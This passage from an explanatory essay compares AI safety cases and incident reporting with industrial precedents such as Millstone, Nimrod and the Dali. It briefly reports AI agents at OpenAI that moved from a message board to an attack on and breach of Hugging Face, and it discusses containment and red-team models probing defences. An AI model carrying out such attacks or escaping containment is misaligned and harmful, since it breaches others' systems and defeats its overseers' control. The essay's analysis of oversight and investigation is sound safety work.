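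David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports until he resigned in 2026, argues in a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws to AI companies' culture. The events of 27 June offer some support for this view, since staff had an alert and an accurate explanation of it but still advised letting the run continue. Clearer rules might also have changed that decision, so the episode does not show whether culture or procedure was the main problem.

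### Why AI may be harder to keep within its scope

A reactor has a small number of operating modes, and its owner decides when to enter them. A general-purpose model can write code, discuss medical symptoms and plan holidays, and users can create a new mode by connecting a tool or writing a different kind of request, without telling the developer. ONR's expectation that a safety case cover every intended mode is much harder to meet for a product whose main attraction is that people can find new uses for it.

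Many of the limits are also unclear. Millstone's owner could compare a calculated pool temperature with 150°F, but no similar number defines a safe reply to someone in distress. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models. They agreed poorly because they weighed safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context differently. A developer can still set a threshold, but other experts could reasonably reject it. Containment is an exception, since whether a model reached the internet is a matter of fact. Safety cases for isolated testing could therefore come closer to the industrial standard than those for conversation.

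AI systems change quickly. Engineers modified the Nimrod twice in ten years, while METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report was out of date for the company's most capable model on the day the review appeared. OpenAI warns that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because several small and apparently unrelated changes around the model can open a gap over days or weeks. It wants its own models to attack its defences continuously and find such gaps first. This is a stronger check than an annual review, but it depends on the attacking models being at least as good at finding flaws as the models the defences must contain.

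AI developers also have less time to react. The Dali's crew relied on the flushing pump for at least seven months before the collision. At OpenAI, two months passed between the first message on the board and the attack on Hugging Face. After the company rebuilt its package service, the agents went from a new message board to a breach in about three days. Even a weekly review could have missed that entire episode.

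Finally, outsiders have less access to the facts. Millstone's owner had to send the NRC an event report, through which the public learned of the mismatch. Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, thinks that the Hugging Face attack would not have qualified as a reportable incident under the California, New York or Illinois laws. METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions to investigate, including what conditions the incident happened in, which safeguards were active, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could allow the basic facts to be published sooner.
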